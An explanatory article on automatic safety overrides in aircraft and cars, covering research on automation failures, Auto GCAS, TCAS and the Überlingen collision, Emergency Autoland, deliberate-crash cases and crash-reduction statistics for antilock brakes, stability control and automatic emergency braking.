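Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues tested the general pattern in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), which combined the results of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, people and machines together performed better in routine operation, and workload tended to fall. But when more highly automated systems failed, people performed worse and understood the situation less well.

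The harm was most likely to appear when automation chose an action, perhaps because people no longer had to work out the choice for themselves. Automation that only gathered and interpreted information did little harm when it failed. An override goes well beyond choosing an action, because it also carries the action out.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose it prevents harm g on each flight when it works and adds harm l on each flight when it fails. If it fails on a share q of flights, it reduces total harm when:

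q < g/(g + l)

If a failure does 10,000 times as much harm as one flight's routine benefit, the automation must fail less than about once in 10,000 flights to be worth having. Failures do more harm as pilots lose practice, so a system that was worth having when its pilots had recently flown older aircraft may need to become more reliable to stay worthwhile.

Onnasch and colleagues combined results by their statistical significance, which shows the direction of an effect better than its size, so their data cannot give values of g or l for an airliner. Many of the experiments also concerned automation that works continuously, whereas an anti-stall system is nearly always idle. The finding is good reason to expect trouble after a protection fails, but it does not show that pilots would be safer without the protection.

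### Making the machine's actions easier to notice

One remedy is to use a sense other than sight to tell pilots what the automation is doing. In *Good Vibrations* (1999), Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter compared the usual visual signals of a mode change with vibrations on the pilot's wrist. Pilots noticed more of the unexpected changes and responded faster with the vibrations, which did not interfere with their visual tasks.

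A vibration can show that something has changed, but little about what or why. Force through the controls, as on Boeing's 777, can also show a direction. But force is ambiguous if the pilot is already moving the column, as in the Q400 simulator session after the Colgan crash. Support for force feedback against stalls comes more from engineering judgement and service experience than from controlled tests.

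Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested clearer displays more directly. They gave 27 pilots simulated approaches in icing conditions, in which ice could form on the wing or the tailplane, each requiring a different recovery. One group flew without help, a second had a display showing where the ice was, and a third had a display showing what to do. Their paper, *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), reports that both displays helped when they were accurate.

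But when the displays were wrong, the pilots did worse than those with no display, and the instructions did more harm than the information about ice. A pilot who knows where the system reports ice can compare that with the aircraft's behaviour, but an instruction to pull or push gives the pilot less to check. This complicates the earlier finding by Inagaki, Takae and Moray that a "Go" or "Abort" display worked better than a conventional one. An instruction saves time, and is most useful when the pilot has only a second or two and the sensors are very reliable. If the sensors' reliability is in doubt, an anti-stall system should also show the measurement it is acting on.

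### Training people to be surprised

Casner advised airlines to vary the exercises and sometimes surprise pilots. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues found that pilots who trained with unpredictable and varied scenarios did better in a later surprise test than pilots who practised in a predictable way. The simulator experiment was small and did not measure whether the benefit lasts for the years that may pass before a real emergency.

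Airline crews trained specifically to handle startle performed equally well in a high-altitude and a low-altitude emergency, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of Gillen's research. The training was meant to help crews manage the period when they cannot think clearly, not to eliminate startle itself, which is a reflex. Success at high altitude depended mostly on identifying the problem correctly, while at low altitude crews also had to manage their time well. Gillen considered the training effective in both cases, but he was judging his own programme.

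Experience with unusual situations may help too. Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected* describes a study of 16 pilots in an A320 simulator, in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed. In Chen's experiment, pilots with more flying hours slowed less after the events. Neither result proves that practice was the cause, because test pilots are a highly selected group and Chen's more experienced pilots were also older.

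Instructors disagree about whether pilots should let a stall exercise develop past the first alarm. Letting it continue shows pilots what a stall feels like, but might teach them to ignore warnings. *Negative transfer of training* describes an experiment in which 40 airline pilots practised stall recoveries for 30 minutes. One group brought on the stalls themselves and delayed the recovery. The other started from a paused simulation and had to recover as soon as it resumed.

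In a later surprise test, the group that had delayed lowered the nose less aggressively and felt more pressed for time. It was somewhat better at recognising the signs of a stall, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers favoured letting pilots experience a developing stall. The results only modestly support this view, because lowering the nose less aggressively may reflect either better judgement or hesitation.

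The same reasoning suggests that pilots of aircraft with a stick pusher should experience the push at least once when they are not expecting it. Announced exercises let them practise allowing the pusher to act, but not recognising that the push is correct.

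## Collision avoidance and total takeover

A pilot can fly into a mountain or another aircraft without coming near a stall. US fighters carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control and flies the aircraft away from the ground. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft but usually leaves them to fly the maneuver.

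### How Auto GCAS finds the last moment

Fighter pilots can black out in hard turns, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target until it is too late to pull up. The US Air Force had 34 ground-collision mishaps between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such collisions account for 75 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and it entered service on the F-16 in late 2014.

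During a flight, the computer repeats these steps:

1. It finds the aircraft's position and looks up the surrounding ground in a stored terrain map.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled to wings-level and pulled up at 5 g.
3. It compares that escape path with the height of the ground, plus a safety margin.
4. If waiting any longer would bring the escape path too close to the ground, it flies the manoeuvre.

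Two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the automatic manoeuvre approaches. The pilot can cancel it by holding down a paddle switch on the stick. Otherwise it happens without any input, even if the pilot is unconscious.

The designers had three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because a system that endangered pilots or spoiled their missions would not stay switched on for long. The order also means the designers would accept some missed activations to avoid false ones.

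A late trigger makes this possible. A pilot in a 30-degree dive at 450 knots might plan to pull out at 5 g and clear the ground by 500 feet. The pull-out loses about 590 feet by the formula given earlier, so the pilot has to start pulling at about 1,090 feet. If the system is set to clear the ground by only 100 feet, a figure invented for this example, it will act at 690 feet. The aircraft is losing 380 feet a second, so the pilot starts to pull about one second before the system would have acted and never notices the system. A system set to act two seconds earlier would take over at 1,450 feet and ruin a safe attack.

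A pilot who has not pulled up by the last moment is very likely in trouble, so p in the threshold formula is high. An anti-stall system has weaker evidence of trouble, because a pilot may fly close to the stall on purpose for several minutes.

Because the system waits before taking over, its recovery has to work. Air Combat Command, which runs most of the Air Force's fighter units, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure over 103 test flights. By the usual statistical rule, this is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 560. A wrong position or an error in the terrain map could also make the system fail, however well it flies the manoeuvre.

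### The student who blacked out over Arizona

In May 2016, a foreign student pilot was practising air combat in an F-16 with the Arizona Air National Guard. He pulled about 8.3 g in a turn and lost consciousness. The jet went into a dive from about 17,000 feet with its afterburner on.

The student's instructor, in another aircraft, told him three times to recover. By then the F-16 was descending at about 55 degrees and 652 knots. At 8,760 feet, Auto GCAS rolled it upright and began to pull up. The student regained consciousness at about this time and pulled up as well, briefly reaching 9.1 g. The aircraft levelled off at about 4,370 feet.

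The same formula gives a height loss of about 3,800 feet for a 5 g pull-out from this dive. The aircraft actually lost about 4,400 feet because it first had to roll upright and build up to 5 g. It was falling 900 feet per second, so the instructor had very little time to get through to the pilot.

The student, whom the Air Force identifies by his call sign, Ocho, later visited the squadron that had tested the system at Edwards Air Force Base. According to Air Force Reserve Command, they met in an auditorium named after Major Aaron George, a pilot from the squadron who died with a photographer in 2001 when their jet hit the ground. The squadron's commander said Auto GCAS could have saved them, but their aircraft did not have it.

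### How many crashes has it prevented?

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, the highest published count. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count is dated. An earlier article by the Air Force Research Laboratory counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020.

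DefenceTalk reported that, before the system entered service, the Air Force expected it to save 14 F-16s, ten people and $530 million over the remaining life of the fleet. If the counts are right, it has already saved more than ten people. But hardly anyone has recorded the successes of stick pushers.

Counting a save still requires investigators to judge, from the aircraft's recordings and the pilot's account, whether it would have crashed without the system. This is easiest when the pilot was unconscious and harder when the pilot was only distracted, because a pilot can pull out more sharply than the system does and so can start later. An F-16 can pull 9 g, and the automatic recovery uses 5. In the student's dive, a 9 g pull-out would have needed only about 1,950 feet, so an alert pilot could have started about two seconds after the system did and still levelled off at the same height.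 Some of the pilots counted as saved might have looked up in time to recover on their own.

The counts also leave out ground collisions that happened despite the system, so they are not enough to calculate a success rate. The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents. Kevin Price, a fighter specialist there and a former F-16 pilot, said it had "essentially solved" the problem on the F-16 versions that first received it. Both claims come from an organisation that helped build the system. Some of the clearest losses involved aircraft that did not have it yet. In April 2019 a Japanese F-35A flew into the Pacific at night, probably because its pilot was disoriented, two months before Lockheed Martin planned to start introducing Auto GCAS on the F-35.

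Pilots seem to have accepted Auto-GCAS. Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), which covers the first year of the research. The pilots generally trusted the system but remained somewhat sceptical. Reports of lives saved increased their trust, and they tended to blame faults on the hardware rather than the idea. They did not think an activation damaged a pilot's reputation, which matters because a pilot who fears embarrassment has a reason to switch the system off.

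The study also raised the concern that pilots may start to use the arrowheads on the display, which show how close the system is to acting, to judge how low they can safely fly. Interviews cannot show how often this happens. If it became common, pilots would give up some of their own safety margin and rely on the system's.

### TCAS and the coordinated escape

The Air Force Research Laboratory says that mid-air collisions cause about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. It has tested a system that steers fighters away from each other as well as from the ground, but when it described that work, the fighters had no suitable encrypted radio link for sharing their positions. Airliners have not had this communication problem for decades, because each carries a transponder, a radio that replies to queries with the aircraft's altitude.

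TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and measures how far away they are. It estimates the time left before two aircraft meet by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. At cruising altitude, it issues a command when about 35 seconds are left. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so they are still about nine miles apart at that point. At lower altitudes, TCAS may wait until 15 seconds are left.

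If both aircraft have the system, the first computer to choose a direction transmits its choice, and the other takes the opposite one. If both choose "climb" at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number changes to "descend". The pilots then have about five seconds to begin a gentle climb or descent, normally reaching 1,500 feet per minute.

Suppose the two aircraft are at the same height and a pilot who obeys moves at that rate for the last 30 seconds. Each would move 750 feet:

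| What the pilots do | Vertical distance when they pass |
|---|---|
| Both obey | 1,500 feet |
| One obeys and the other stays level | 750 feet |
| One obeys and the other moves the same way at the same rate | 0 feet |

A pilot can safely ignore a TCAS instruction only by doing nothing or by moving in the commanded direction anyway. Doing the opposite can leave the pilot worse off than if neither aircraft had TCAS.

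### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The controller in Zurich who was responsible for both noticed the conflict late. He was working alone and handling another aircraft from a second screen, and some of his equipment was out of use for maintenance.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
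|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend; the 757 obeys |
| 29 | The controller tells the Tupolev again to descend quickly, and its crew continues down |
| 22 | TCAS commands the 757 to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board |

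The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, and the captain answered that the controller was sending them down. The crew had no way to check which command was right. The controller's had come first, and they could reasonably expect him to have full information, but he did not know what TCAS had commanded. He also gave the crew the wrong position for the other aircraft, so they were looking for it on the wrong side.

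Germany's BFU listed two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew followed his instruction even though it contradicted TCAS. It also found that the international rules, national rules and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as more important than TCAS, so the crew had arguably followed the manual.

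A near-collision between two Japan Airlines jets in January 2001 had already served as a warning. A controller mixed up the two aircraft, and one captain followed the controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS command to climb. He avoided the other jet with a violent last-second dive, and about 100 people on board were injured.

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the command. Once a pilot reports a TCAS command, the controller stops giving that aircraft instructions to climb or descend. Stall and terrain warnings still take priority over TCAS.

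Under the rule, pilots must follow TCAS when it conflicts with the controller, but they still fly the aircraft themselves. Before the Überlingen collision, both aircraft were descending, and TCAS did not reverse either command. Engineers have since improved the software so that it is better at detecting this situation and commanding one aircraft to change direction.

### Do pilots obey?

Pilots do not always follow the rules. Kuchar and Drumm, in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), reported radar measurements of pilots' responses near Boston. Only 13 per cent responded as quickly and strongly as the designers had assumed. Another 63 per cent moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24 per cent moved the wrong way.

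If two crews each had a 24 per cent chance of going the wrong way, independently of each other, at least one would do so in 42 per cent of encounters. The risk of collision was lower than that, because many encounters would have ended safely without any manoeuvre, and some of the Boston pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and decided that they could avoid it themselves. But a pilot can easily look at the wrong aircraft, and cannot see what TCAS has told the other crew to do.

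Pilots also have some reason to doubt TCAS, because it does not take into account what they intend to do. For example, an airliner may be climbing at 3,000 feet per minute to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. When it is 1,500 feet below, TCAS calculates that the two will be at the same height in 30 seconds. It may then issue a command even though the autopilot was about to level off. Airbus has developed a function that makes the autopilot level off more gently when there is traffic nearby, which prevents many of these commands.

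Airbus also addressed the slow and wrong responses by letting the autopilot fly a TCAS command by itself, on the A380 from 2009 and later on other models. If the pilot is flying by hand, the display shows how far to raise or lower the nose. An automatic response removes most of the five-second delay and the risk that a startled pilot will pull too hard. The crew can still disconnect the autopilot and take over, so they can reject a command based on a wrong altitude from the other aircraft.

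Boeing assumed with MCAS that pilots would respond within three seconds. TCAS was designed around a similar assumption, and the Boston measurements show how optimistic it was, even for a spoken command that named the required action. Auto GCAS doesn't depend on how quickly the pilot responds. Slow responses are less of a problem for TCAS than they would be for a last-second system, because TCAS issues its commands much earlier and even a weak response usually adds some distance between the aircraft.

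### When the pilot cannot act

Garmin's Emergency Autoland goes further than Auto GCAS by completing the flight. It chooses an airport, radios air traffic control in a synthetic voice, lands and stops on the runway. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically if it detects that the pilot has stopped responding. According to Mint's *In a world of drones and self-driving cars, can technology secure flights*, more than 2,000 aircraft have it.

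Autoland's first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged automatically and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. It also broadcast automated radio messages saying that the pilot was incapacitated.

The pilots, however, were awake. The operator said they had put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system on because the situation was complex. Autoland's assessment of the crew was therefore wrong, but it activated at a good time, because people who lose oxygen at high altitude often do not notice that their judgement is failing. The pilots could have switched Autoland off at any time with one button, which is why a designer can let it start on fairly weak evidence.

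This emergency shows that the system can complete a landing outside a test programme. It does not test the system's most important purpose, because the crew could probably have landed without it.

The same button would make Autoland useless against a pilot who wants to crash.

### Why envelope protection did not stop Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings Airbus A320 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot locked him out and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. France's BEA, which investigates air accidents, concluded that the co-pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately.

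The descent did not approach any of the A320's hard limits. The aircraft lost roughly 33,000 feet in ten minutes. At an assumed 400 knots, this is a slope of about 5 degrees, while the protection allows the nose to point 15 degrees down. Envelope protection keeps the aircraft flyable but has no information about where the ground is. The A320 had a separate terrain warning system, but the co-pilot ignored its warnings to pull up.

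A simple block on selecting an autopilot altitude below the terrain ahead might have helped, since a pilot almost never has a good reason to select one in cruise. But the co-pilot could still have disconnected the autopilot and flown down by hand. An automatic pull-up like that of Auto GCAS would deal with this too, but only if he could not cancel it, and Auto GCAS lets the pilot cancel the pull-up.

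The locked cockpit door was also a kind of hard limit. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FAA and then regulators worldwide required reinforced doors that open only from inside. Hindustan Times' *Flydubai cockpit attack* explains that on many airliners the cabin crew can request entry with a keypad, and the door unlocks after a short delay unless someone in the cockpit refuses. Designers let whoever was in the cockpit make the final decision, which works against a hijacker in the cabin but fails if the attacker is the pilot.

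After the crash, EASA recommended that two authorised people stay in the cockpit throughout a flight, then relaxed this in 2016. It restored the recommendation on 18 May 2026, according to *Bảo vệ buồng lái khi nguy cơ đến từ chính phi công*, an article on cockpit security in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai.

### The attack on flydubai 1073

On 30 September 2026, two pilots were in the cockpit of a flydubai Boeing 737 MAX 8 flying from Dubai to Tel Aviv. Prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates allege that the co-pilot attacked the captain with the aircraft's emergency axe. In their statement of 9 October, carried in WAM's *UAE Attorney-General announces updates on investigation into the flydubai flight FZ1073 incident* (2026), they say that he meant to fly the aircraft into the passenger terminal at Ben Gurion Airport and that he confessed in the presence of his lawyer. No court has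 tested the allegations, and the investigation is still open.

According to the same statement, a pilot on board for the return flight saw the cockpit door repeatedly opening and closing, used the access code to enter, and restrained the co-pilot with the help of a crew member and passengers. The Times of Israel's *UAE confirms flydubai copilot was planning 9/11-style ‘suicide attack’ on Ben Gurion* instead reports that the injured captain opened the door. The return flight's captain and co-pilot landed the aircraft safely at Tabuk, in Saudi Arabia.

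During the struggle, the aircraft fell more than 14,000 feet in under 30 seconds, according to Flightradar24 data in the Khaleej Times article *Flydubai reserves further comment as probe into FZ1073 ‘terrorist act’ continues* (2026). The Times of Israel gives 16,000 feet and reports that the co-pilot is believed to have put the aircraft into a dive after his original plan failed. The prosecutors' statement does not explain the dive. The Associated Press reported that the dive tore off most of the rudder.

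Unlike in the Germanwings case, a hard limit might have helped here. Assuming a speed of about 500 knots, the aircraft's path was more than 30 degrees below the horizontal. The 737 has no protection against that. Airbus's limit of 15 degrees nose-down would have roughly halved the rate of descent. The aircraft would still have been heading for the ground, but people trying to get into the cockpit would have had more time.

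### Boeing's reported plans

On 8 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing was considering the threat of deliberate crashes as it designed its next generation of airliners. ПРАЙМ's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian agency's summary, says that pilots would keep final authority but that new automatic safeguards could make it harder to crash a plane, by accident or on purpose. The Journal's report relies on unnamed sources, and Boeing declined to comment to the newspaper on preventing deliberate crashes.

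The size of the problem is also disputed. Arvinte (2026), in *Cel mai mare pericol la zborul cu avionul*, relays the newspaper's figure of at least 800 deaths since 2005 in crashes that US officials have confirmed or suspected to be deliberate. These include the crashes of Malaysia Airlines flight 370 in 2014, a China Eastern aircraft in 2022 and an Air India aircraft in 2025. Those three killed 631 people, more than three-quarters of 800, and local investigators have not reached the same conclusion about any of them. The Air India aircraft also lost thrust just after take-off, so it had no power to climb and an automatic pull-up could not have saved it.

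In 2006 Boeing patented an "uninterruptible" autopilot. If the system detected a security breach, it would disconnect the cockpit controls and let a pilot on the ground fly the aircraft through an encrypted satellite link. No airliner has carried it. Dagens PS's *Stora hotet mot flygsäkerheten* gives the risk of hacking as one reason.

### Hacking, false activation and who decides

The threshold formula treats false triggers as accidents that happen at a steady rate, an assumption that doesn't hold for hacking. An attacker would look for a flaw and might exploit it on many aircraft at once. A hacked remote takeover system would give someone outside the aircraft the power that the Germanwings co-pilot had inside it. A system without a link to the ground is harder to attack, but it also can't transfer control to anyone outside the aircraft.

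False activation is a problem even without an attacker, because deliberate crashes are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot tries to crash one flight in 100 million, the system stops every attempt, and one false takeover in 100 destroys the aircraft. At one false takeover per million flights, the system would cause as many crashes as it prevented. If airlines made 35 million flights a year, it would prevent one crash and cause another about every three years. The system would have to be far more reliable than that to be clearly worth having, and nobody could establish so low a rate of false takeovers in a test programme.

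A system designed to detect a pilot's bad intentions would struggle to avoid mistakes, because a good pilot descends faster after a loss of cabin pressure than the Germanwings co-pilot did. A system that reacts only to the ground has an easier task, since it need not intervene until almost any innocent pilot would have pulled up. A version of Auto GCAS that pilots could not cancel would therefore probably make fewer mistakes than the first kind of system.

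A terrain-based system would have a large gap, however, because it would have to let aircraft descend towards airports to land. The alleged target of the flydubai attack was an airport terminal, which stands close to the runways. The system would also not stop a pilot from shutting down the engines.

Remote takeover would also require someone to have the authority to lock out a crew. The Indian Express' *Smit Machchhar’s heroism forces a rethink of cockpit safety*, an opinion article, argues that airliners lack remote takeover partly because no regulator will say who should have that authority. An airline, a government and an air traffic controller might disagree about what to do with an aircraft that has stopped answering its radio, and they might have only minutes to decide. The article would accept either a fully autonomous aircraft or one with two people in the cockpit, each able to check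 the other.

On flydubai 1073, that check nearly failed, and other pilots on board saved the flight by taking back the controls. A lockout that nobody in the cockpit could reverse would have stopped them too, leaving the machine or a pilot on the ground to land a 737 with most of its rudder missing. Any such system therefore needs a safe way to return control, and someone has to decide who in the cockpit should get it.

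## Automatic braking in cars and trains

Drivers can usually reduce danger by slowing down, whereas an aircraft in flight must keep moving. Road crashes are also common enough for researchers to measure an override's effects, while airliner accidents are generally too rare.

### Antilock brakes and stability control

A driver who stamps on the brake pedal can lock the wheels, and a car with locked front wheels slides straight ahead no matter how the driver steers. Antilock brakes measure the speed of each wheel and, many times a second, release and reapply the brake on any wheel that is about to lock. The computer therefore brakes that wheel less than the driver commands.

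On test tracks, antilock brakes shortened stops on wet roads and let drivers steer while braking. But in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (2009), Kahane and Dang of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, found almost no net change in fatal crashes. Cars with antilock brakes had 13 per cent fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and 12 per cent fewer with other vehicles on wet roads, but 9 per cent more fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road. They had 6 per cent fewer crashes of all severities combined.

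One explanation was that drivers took more risks because they trusted the brakes. A study of Munich taxis supported this, since taxis with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as those without. But Kahane and Dang found an increase mainly in one kind of crash, and extra risk-taking should increase most kinds.

Panicked steering would better explain that pattern. Drivers in a panic turn the wheel hard, which does little when the front wheels are locked but can send a car with antilock brakes off the road. NHTSA tested this by surprising drivers with obstacles on a track. Some steered too hard, but few left the road as a result, so the cause remains uncertain.

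Electronic stability control deals with the loss of control itself. It uses the steering angle to estimate how fast the driver wants the car to turn. In a simplified form, the intended rate of rotation is:

r = Vδ/(L + KV²)

A stability control computer calculates how fast a car should be turning as Vδ / (L + KV²), where V is the car's speed, δ the angle of the front wheels in radians, L the distance between the front and rear axles, and K a constant that describes how the car handles. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with its front wheels turned 0.04 radians, an L of 2.7 metres and a K of 0.0025 should turn at about 12 degrees per second. If a gyroscope measures 20 degrees per second, the rear of the car is sliding outwards, and the computer brakes the outer front wheel to pull the nose back. If the car is turning too slowly, the computer usually brakes the inner rear wheel. It can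 also cut engine power. It does not need the driver's approval for any of these actions.

Dang's *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) Systems* (2007), also for NHTSA, compared models from before and after they gained the system. As a control group she used crashes that stability control could hardly affect, such as those in which another car hit a stationary one. Two other studies used different data:

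| Study | Crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Dang, United States | Fatal single-vehicle crashes, cars | 36% |
| Dang, United States | Fatal single-vehicle crashes, light trucks and vans | 63% |
| Dang, United States | Fatal rollovers, cars | 70% |
| Farmer (2010), United States | Fatal single-vehicle crashes | 49% |
| Farmer (2010), United States | Fatal multiple-vehicle crashes | 20% |
| Lie and colleagues (2006), Sweden | Serious and fatal loss-of-control crashes on wet roads | 56% (±24 points) |

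The effects differ in size, but they are largest in crashes that begin with a skid, as expected. If the whole result came from safer drivers buying newer cars, Farmer should have found similar reductions in both kinds of fatal crash.

Stability control also has an advantage over an anti-stall system because the driver seldom has reason to fight it. It uses the driver's steering as the goal and corrects the car when the car doesn't follow it. In terms of the threshold formula, a car turning twice as fast as the driver is steering it to is almost never doing what the driver wants.

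### When emergency braking has to act

An automatic emergency braking system detects an imminent crash and then, as the US Department of Transportation describes it, brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently. Cameras, radar or both measure the distance d to an obstacle and the speed v at which the car is closing on it. The time to collision, if neither changes speed, is:

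T = d/v

As T falls, a typical system first sounds a warning, then brakes gently, and finally brakes hard. Gentle braking gains time and does little harm if the computer is wrong. On many cars the driver can cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator firmly or steering sharply. This helps an alert driver who is about to change lanes, but a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake may also cancel the braking.

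Stopping from speed v at a deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, so hard braking must begin while T is at least v/2a. That minimum time grows with speed, but swerving sideways by a distance y at a sideways acceleration s takes √(2y/s) seconds at any speed. The table assumes braking at 0.9 g and a swerve of 1.8 metres at 0.5 g, and leaves out the delay before the brakes reach full force.

| Speed towards a stationary car | Last moment to brake | Last moment to swerve |
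|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.5 seconds before impact | 0.9 seconds before impact |
| 50 km/h | 0.8 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 80 km/h | 1.3 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 100 km/h | 1.6 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

At town speeds, the computer can still prevent a collision if it waits until the driver can no longer steer clear. A driver who has done nothing by then is almost certainly making a mistake. Auto GCAS works on the same principle. At 100 km/h, the computer must brake 0.7 seconds before the driver loses the chance to steer clear to avoid a collision, so it will sometimes brake for a driver who was about to pull out and overtake. If designers delay the braking to avoid interrupting such drivers, the car will slow down before some collisions but not prevent them.

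### What millions of crash records show

The largest study of emergency braking is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA share data. It matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 American states and identified 7.7 million vehicles that had crashed, 2.1 million of them in crashes relevant to the systems under study.

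Nobody knew how far each vehicle had been driven, so the analysts estimated exposure from the crashes themselves. They assumed that emergency braking does not change how often another vehicle hits a car from behind. Those crashes therefore served as a measure of time spent in traffic. The basic estimate is:

E = 1 − (A/B)/(C/D)

A is the number of equipped vehicles that hit the vehicle in front, and B is the number that were hit from behind. C and D are the same counts for vehicles without the system. If A were 500 and B, C and D were each 1,000, E would be 50 per cent.

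| Crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle in front, all severities | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| The same, with moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| The same, with serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |
| The same, with serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% |

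The number of injury crashes falls both when the system prevents a crash and when it makes one mild enough that no one is hurt, and the study cannot separate the two. PARTS suggests that the effect is smaller for the worst rear-end crashes because they often involve high speeds or impaired drivers. The systems have also improved, preventing 45.5 per cent of rear-end crashes in vehicles from model years 2015 to 2017 and 51.6 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023. They were less effective for older drivers, in bad weather and on large pickup trucks.

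These estimates would be too high if careful drivers were more likely to buy equipped cars. A careful driver hits fewer cars but still gets hit from behind, so A/B would be low even without the system. PARTS adjusted for the driver's age and sex, alcohol, distraction, seat-belt use, weather, speed limit and other factors. For model years from 2020, it also subtracted an estimate of the general advantage of newer cars, because too few cars from those years lacked the system for a fair comparison.

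Automatic braking may also make the control crashes more common, which would exaggerate its benefit. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared crash rates per insured vehicle in *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates* (2017). Cars with both a warning and automatic braking hit the vehicle in front 50 per cent less often, but other vehicles hit them from behind 20 per cent more often. If that increase also occurred in the PARTS data, the real reduction in rear-end crashes would be about 39 per cent rather than 49. A 10 per cent increase would eliminate the estimated benefit for pedestrians.

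Another result from PARTS suggests that neither bias is that large. The study used the same control crashes to assess lane departure warnings, which alert a driver who drifts out of the lane. If equipped cars were hit from behind 20 per cent more often, warnings that had no effect would still appear to prevent 17 per cent of crashes in which a car runs off the road. Careful buyers would inflate the figure further. Yet cars with only the warning had 2 per cent fewer of these crashes, with an interval from −0.5 to 4.7 per cent. This check is imperfect, because not every car with lane warnings also had emergency braking.

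The effect on pedestrian crashes is less certain. Cicchino's *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022) found a reduction of about 27 per cent, three times the PARTS estimate and well outside its confidence interval. The two studies covered different vehicles and used different comparisons. Cicchino found no benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning. About three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so even her higher estimate does not mean that the systems prevent a quarter of pedestrian deaths.

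Data on rear-end crashes also provide a real-world test of Inagaki and Sheridan's claim that a warning cannot prevent more accidents than automatic action. In Cicchino's 2017 study, warnings alone reduced these crashes by 27 per cent, and warnings with braking reduced them by 50 per cent. PARTS found the same ranking for lane systems. Cars that could steer themselves back into the lane as well as warn the driver had about 5 per cent fewer road-departure crashes (interval 3.1 to 7.4 per cent).

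That is still a small effect for a system that can steer the car. PARTS recorded only whether a car was built with a system, and it cites earlier research showing that drivers use lane-keeping systems less than the others. Drivers can also resist a steering correction because it is gentle.

IIHS found that automatic emergency braking also reduced rear-end crash rates for pickup trucks by 43 per cent, according to Auto Dealer Today.

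### Braking for no reason

Cars sometimes brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there, which drivers call phantom braking. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 complaints in nine months. Drivers reported sudden braking at motorway speeds, often several times in one journey. Many were using Tesla's driver-assistance functions, so emergency braking was not necessarily the cause. In the same month NHTSA began investigating false emergency braking in Honda's CR-V and Accord, and in 2024 it extended that inquiry to nearly 3 million cars. Honda suggested that some of the complaining drivers did not understand the system's limits.

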